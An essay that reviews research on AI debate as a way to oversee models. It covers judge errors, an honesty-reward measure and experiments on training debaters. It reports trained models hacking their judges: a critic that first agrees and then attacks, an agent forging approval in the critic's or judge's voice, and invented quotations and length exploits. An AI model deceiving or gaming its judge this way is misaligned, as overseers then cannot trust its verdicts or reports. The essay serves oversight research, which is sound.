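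On code, the weaker judges more often took a claim or an example as proof. They repeated what a debater had said as if they had verified it, or ran only the test cases a debater had supplied. In one problem, the program had to produce a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted a faulty program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes must have a sum of at least 5, but that the program allowed sums of 3 and 4. The judge then wrote its own test and found the error.

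Ben could use this failure when Ana asks what time the ferry left the quay. He might reply that he has already shown it was punctual, and list three other evenings when it left as soon as its doors closed. A judge who treats examples as proof will write that Ben has established when the ferry left, although he has said nothing about the evening Ana asked about.

A specific counterexample doesn't always prevent these mistakes. In a debate that gpt-oss-20B judged, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

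### Little reaction to rebuttals

In this study, the speeches after the critic's opening made almost no difference, even though debaters are most likely to dodge a question or change an answer after being challenged. In the pairings on puzzles and code where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. In the programming debates between the Qwen3.5-122B models, the later speeches changed 36 of 976 verdicts and did not improve accuracy. Letting the judge ask questions also brought no significant benefit in early tests.

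Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, did react to the later speeches on code. They moved 104 of its verdicts from rejecting the solution to accepting it and only 28 the other way, with almost no change in accuracy. It seems proposers could persuade this judge whether or not they were right.

The researchers did not count dodged questions or changed answers, and there may have been few of either. No experiment published in 2026 appears to have measured whether AI judges penalise them. Kenton and colleagues even instruct their judge to rule only on Alice's original solution.

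Some transcripts also cast doubt on treating consistency as a sign of honesty. One critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and rejected a correct solution. When the proposer quoted the row again, the critic repeated its mistake. In the debate about the four quadrants, another critic raised a sound objection and then dropped it. The judge went back to the objection, checked it against all five examples and correctly rejected the grid. A judge who rewarded debaters for sticking to their claims would have believed the first critic's misreading and discounted the second critic's objection.

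Telling the judge to be suspicious also has risks. The original instructions for the programming debates warned that a proposer defending its own code might be biased, and told the judge to verify everything independently. In one case, the judge invented a bug in a correct program that both debaters had endorsed. Simpler instructions improved Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77, but made gpt-oss-20B perform worse. A warning about evasive debaters would need testing on each model, because it could lead the judge to make false accusations as well as help it catch evasion.

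### Whether honesty pays

High judge accuracy doesn't prove that a protocol rewards honesty. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine an AI system that chooses its own answer and a judge who always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to over 90% of their sample questions, so a judge who always believed it would be over 90% accurate. But the judge would provide no oversight, because a lie would earn the same reward as the truth.

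Their alternative is the agent score difference, which compares what an AI system would earn by arguing for the true answer with what it would earn by arguing for the false one:

log *p* − log *q*

Here *p* is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the system defends it, and *q* is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the system defends that instead. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6, the difference in their natural logarithms is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the difference is zero. In a debate where identical models speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript in both cases, so *q* = 1 − *p* and the measure again depends only on how much the judge believes the true answer. Taking the difference matters for consultancy, where *p* and *q* come from separate conversations.

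Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version of the measure that simplifies to 2(*p* − *q*), with a maximum of 2. In their experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged 100 primary-school mathematics problems, and some of the stronger models arguing to it had calculators.

| Method | Score difference | Average gap between *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37–1.42 | 68–71 points |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
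| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy with questions | 0.28–0.37 | 14–18 points |

Debate rewarded honesty most, but only slightly more than having the judge ignore the AI system and reward whichever answer it already believed. Consultancy, in which the judge questions one adviser, did far worse than a single argument without questions. The researchers suspect the conversation gave advisers more chances to manipulate the judge.

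The experiment was small, and its dishonest debaters were instructed to lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, so a model told to lie may be less convincing than one that believes a false answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average. A debater that redefines a word only when it is about to lose could leave the average almost unchanged but still benefit each time it does so.

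## What happens when debaters are trained to win over the judge

A judge who copes with ordinary debaters may still fail once training starts to reinforce whatever fools the judge, because ordinary tests can miss a rare trick. Suppose one debate in 1,000 contains a trick that nearly always works. A test of 200 debates has an 82% chance of missing it. The trick would turn up about 50 times by chance alone in the first 100 training steps, at 512 debates per step.

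A trick may also transfer to new questions more easily than real skill. Kenton and colleagues found that when a model was trained to please an AI judge on one set of mathematics problems, its reward carried over to new problems better than that of a model trained on the correct answers. They attribute this to the AI judge making similar mistakes on all sorts of problems, whereas each problem may need different mathematics.

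The earliest attempts at training debaters showed little sign of this danger. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* described debaters that practised against copies of themselves in front of a trained judge. The training did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a gain of 4 percentage points from debate training and none from training consultants. Both projects used questions about long passages and assigned each debater an answer, so training could change how well a debater argued but not which answer it gave. In 2026, researchers began training debaters that choose their own answers.

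### A critic that agrees and then attacks

The closest published case of a debater changing its answer in front of a judge comes from a July 2026 update by a team in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. The team was testing whether debate training makes a model's solutions more accurate, and found the change of answer by accident.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. The judge was Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B itself in a comparison run. Training updated the debaters but never the judge. In the longer of the team's two formats, a debate had four turns:

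1. The proposer gives a solution.
2. The critic assesses it.
3. The proposer replies.
4. The critic gives a final response.

The judge then ruled on the solution, and the critic did best if the judge rejected it. The shorter format stopped after the critic's assessment.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. In the four-turn format, it also learned to delay the attack, first writing that "the proposal appears correct" and then declaring in its last turn that "the proposal is INCORRECT". The team called this a back-stab. They did not analyse why it worked, but it may have been because the proposer had no criticism to answer in its reply and no turn left once the criticism came.

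The Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly and less severely.

A flat reversal in two short statements should be easier to notice than a shift in what "displacement" means, but the judge may not have seen both statements. The team writes that the judge's prompt came from "(some subset of) the debate transcript", without specifying which turns it contained. If the judge read only the final response, it couldn't have noticed the reversal. If it read both statements and missed the contradiction, premise (A) would fail. If it noticed the contradiction and sided with the critic anyway, it might have taken the reversal for an honest correction.

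Changing an answer doesn't by itself prove dishonesty, but an honest critic would point to the faulty step and explain why it had missed the error. A judge could ask for that explanation without knowing how to solve the problem.

The team's evidence comes from one training run, with a single random seed, for each combination of format and judge. They say other runs looked similar, but they had not yet done a larger analysis. They found the reversals by reading transcripts and do not report how common they were. The fall in accuracy can't be attributed to the reversals alone, because the critic was also learning to make harsher attacks. Showing a judge the same debates with and without the critic's first assessment would separate the two effects.

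### Better solutions from worse verdicts

The proposer's solutions kept getting more accurate even as the judge rejected more of the correct ones. With the Llama judge, debate training produced better solutions than consultancy training, but worse ones than training on the correct answers. With the Qwen judge, all the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start.

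The solutions can improve because the proposer learns from differences in reward. Imagine a judge who gives one yes-or-no verdict on each of 100 solutions, 60 of them correct:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 40% | 5% |
| Judge accuracy | 72% | 50% |
| Extra reward for being correct | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The judge's accuracy falls from 72% to 50%, but a correct solution still earns more reward on average than a wrong one, so training still favours correct solutions. It would favour neither if the judge accepted both kinds equally often, and it would make the proposer worse if the judge accepted wrong solutions more often.

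The reward also becomes less informative as the judge rejects more attempts. The MATS team had the model attempt each question eight times and compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. If the judge rejects all eight, every reward is the same and the proposer learns nothing from that question. With four correct and four wrong attempts, the judge would reject all eight about a third of the time at the late acceptance rates in the example, and about 90% of the time if those rates fell to 2% and 0.5%. The proposer could therefore improve for a while and then stall, even though correct solutions were still slightly more likely to be accepted.

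The team's results are consistent with this explanation but don't show that it is right. The team did not compare a trained critic with an untrained one, so they couldn't tell how much the critic's training contributed to the better solutions.

### Google DeepMind's longer training runs

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported better results with more capable models. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both the solver, Alice, and the critic, Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. It could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. Alice solved slightly fewer than the judge at first, but soon solved more.

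For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob, so she only had to convince the judge. She learned to cheat by impersonating Bob or the judge, usually to approve of her own work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions did this. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge often just repeated her steps.

In one example, a boss delivers letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and a secretary always types the letter on top of the pile. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done, and the question is how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters. Alice assumed that letter 9 would arrive straight after lunch and answered 128. She then wrote Bob's verdict for him, "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." The judge accepted her answer, but the correct one is 704, because letter 9 may already be done or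 may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters.

When Bob was present, Alice stopped impersonating people, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at these levels:

| Alice's reward came from | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| The judge, after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

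Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, or 2.1 of 4.7 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warned that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They trained four times with debate, three times without Bob and once with the correct answers.

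The paper puts more emphasis on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell as training continued, but with him it stayed near its highest level. On tasks with no known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so continuing to train has to be safe.

Bob sometimes exposed a flaw in Alice's answer, as the researchers had hoped. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and she answered about 15.86. In under 100 words, Bob explained that no positive numbers could produce the value her solution relied on. He was right, since the minimum is about 15.97, and the judge rejected her answer.

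But Bob also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, he learned to use bold type and capital letters, and to demand that the judge reject solutions for "catastrophic" flaws. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. One set of instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, while another told him to attack as strongly as possible. He ended up behaving the same way under both, because he was rewarded only when Alice lost votes.

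#### The limit on Bob's words

These results depended on limiting Bob's visible criticism to 50, 100 or 150 words, though he could reason privately at any length. In preliminary runs without a limit, his criticisms grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long replies. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

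The limit may explain much of the difference from the MATS results. The MATS critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or several hundred words. Its opponent's solutions also had less room to improve, because Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is why the MATS team handicapped the model by restricting its private reasoning. Bob spoke only once in every format DeepMind tested, so he could not agree first and attack later. DeepMind's successful experiments therefore did not test whether a judge would penalise such a reversal.

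#### A weaker judge and a reply from Alice

DeepMind also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. Bob responded by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. The judge's prompt included both the solution and the problem, so the judge could have caught these lies by checking the text.

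Letting Alice reply to Bob made the judge pay more attention to the mathematics, and her solutions became almost as accurate as with the normal judge and no reply. However, her replies also fell short of honest debate, as she used capitals and accused Bob of misconduct. The reply brought no benefit with the normal judge, whose verdicts had already held up without it.

### More rounds and stronger selection

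In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, tried a cheaper way to challenge a judge with persuasive arguments. Like Khan and colleagues, they used best-of-*N* sampling, which generates many versions of each argument and selects the most convincing one, without changing the model. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, at a cost of about $500.

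The pressure depends on how many versions compete. If *n* of the 50 solutions are drawn at random, with repeats allowed, the solution ranked *r* from the bottom is selected with probability:

(*r*/50)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/50)<sup>*n*</sup>

The judge's favourite has *r* = 50. It has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. If the judge's favourites tend to be wrong, accuracy falls as *n* rises.

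Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions to ten programming problems, and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B judged them with a single word. When nobody criticised the solutions, stronger selection made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a reply from the proposer raised accuracy further. Both additions also helped with visual puzzles. On formal proofs, the critic helped but the reply lowered accuracy.

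More rounds therefore reduced judge hacking in most of these tests, whereas Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals among debaters who weren't under such pressure. The gains on programming and puzzles didn't come from length alone, since letting the proposer think for longer helped less than debate did. But Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments. It also told the critics and proposers never to concede, so the experiments couldn't show whether a critic would learn to agree first and then attack.

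Best-of-*N* sampling is also unlikely to turn up a trick that the model almost never uses unprompted. A trick that appears in one criticism in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 50. Training can reinforce such a trick after one rare success, so a protocol that holds up under best-of-*N* sampling may still fail in training.

#### Whether the critic needs training

Selecting the most damaging criticisms brought no clear improvement over using ordinary ones. A follow-up comment on the study suggests that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary criticisms helped more. If so, developers could avoid training the critic, which would then have no chance to learn to shout or reverse itself.

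Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, an untrained critic did no better than no critic, and sometimes did worse. The results probably differ because Alice trained for many steps and could learn what a fixed critic overlooks, whereas best-of-*N* selection only chooses among solutions the proposer would have written anyway. Developers may therefore need to keep training the critic even though this teaches it to mislead the judge.

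### Whether a lying critic matters

Kenton and colleagues accept that "Bob may lie" even when debate is working correctly. They compare him to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob doesn't need to be honest as long as his attacks make that answer more accurate.

In the MATS runs, solutions improved while the critic misled the judge. In some runs with the weakened judge, DeepMind told Bob to lie. He made up errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts were worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as with the standard Bob. Even when DeepMind also told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

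A criticism can be false and still push the reward in the right direction. Arcadia Alignment gives an example in which a program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point on a branching path. The critic tested it on three points in a line, starting from the middle, and said that the answer should be 4, while the program gave 6. The judge rejected the program with near certainty. The program and the critic were both wrong, because the true answer is 5. The first move always reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, even though the judge didn't notice that the critic's figure was wrong.

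The main objection is that a judge who can't resist a lying critic may also miss real flaws. Suppose an empty attack makes the judge reject 90% of solutions, right or wrong, while pointing out a real flaw raises this to 95%. A critic then gains only 5 percentage points by finding the flaw, and may stop looking. The proposer also gains only 5 points by avoiding it. The collapse DeepMind saw without a word limit shows that an unrestrained critic can ruin the solutions too. The limit prevents this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

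Bob's conduct may also matter because he and Alice are the same model. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards partly because a model rewarded for cheating may learn to cheat more generally. But their training rewards Bob for bluffing and updates the weights he shares with Alice. The model might learn to lie only when playing the critic, or the habit might spread to other tasks. The experiment measured only whether Alice's final answers to mathematics problems were correct, so we can't tell which happened.

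So far, the evidence supports DeepMind's position for mathematics, where researchers can check that the solutions are improving. The evidence is much weaker for tasks without known answers, which are the tasks debate is meant for. On those tasks, a developer would see the judge reject most proposals and wouldn't know whether the proposals were bad or the critic was fooling the judge. Anyone who relies on the verdict itself, for example to decide whether to trust finished work, needs a judge who can resist the critic.

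### Possible repairs

The MATS team proposes a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. But somebody has to decide when the proposer has shown this. Suppose an empty attack raises the critic's average reward by 0.5, and the penalty is 2. If the judge upholds the proposer's complaint against 30% of empty attacks, the penalty lowers the critic's average reward by 0.6, which is more than the attack adds.

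But if the judge also upholds 30% of complaints against genuine criticisms, those are no longer worth making either, assuming they bring the same gain. If it upholds only 5%, the critic loses 0.1 on average for each genuine criticism, which is still worth making. The penalty therefore works only if the judge can tell empty attacks from genuine criticisms, and the trained critic has already made that difficult. A proposer with a wrong solution would also learn to complain about sound criticisms, and the accusations in Alice's replies suggest how this might look.

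A narrower penalty could target the back-stab. The critic would say "correct" or "incorrect" in its first turn, and could change that verdict later only by naming the step it had missed. Software could detect the change, and the judge would only have to check the named step. This would protect honest corrections, at least when the judge can follow the mathematics. However, the critic could avoid the penalty by saying "incorrect" from the start, so the rule would not stop empty attacks.

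Rules must also allow for critics that correct themselves before finding a real error. Arcadia Alignment turned off its critics' private reasoning to save money, so they often raised a supposed flaw, realised it was not real and tried another. By the time they found a real flaw, the judge had reason to distrust them. Letting critics think privately first would avoid many of these false starts and make a later change of answer more informative.

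The MATS team also suggests simultaneous final statements, so that the critic can't tailor its last attack to the proposer's reply. This would remove part of the critic's advantage, but the back-stab could still work. After reading that its solution "appears correct", the proposer would write its final statement without knowing that an attack was coming, so the attack would still go unanswered.

Two other rules would address that directly. One would ban new objections in final statements, and the other would give the proposer the last word whenever the critic raises a new objection. DeepMind's results with the weakened judge favour giving the proposer a reply, but Arcadia Alignment's results on formal proofs show that this can also help wrong solutions. The best speaking order may depend on the judge and the task. Human judges may also react differently, since they seemed to favour the first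 speaker in the detective-story debates.

Rewarding the critic for telling the truth would be a more direct solution. Kenton and colleagues tested this by using the correct answers to reward Bob whenever the judge reached the right verdict. When they rewarded him for classifying solutions himself, he learned to do it reasonably well. But he was slow to learn to convince the judge, perhaps because its verdicts were noisy or rarely changed. Developers would also need correct answers to train Bob this way, although they might train him on problems with known answers and hope that his honesty carried over to others.

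Better judges should help, but they may only delay the problem. The Qwen judge was as capable as the debaters, and its verdicts still deteriorated. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models trained hard enough will find weaknesses in any fixed source of rewards, however intelligent. Developers could retrain the judge as new tricks appear, using debates that people have checked, but they would have to find the tricks first. In this case, the proposer's accuracy had risen with no sign of trouble, and the MATS team noticed the trick by reading transcripts.
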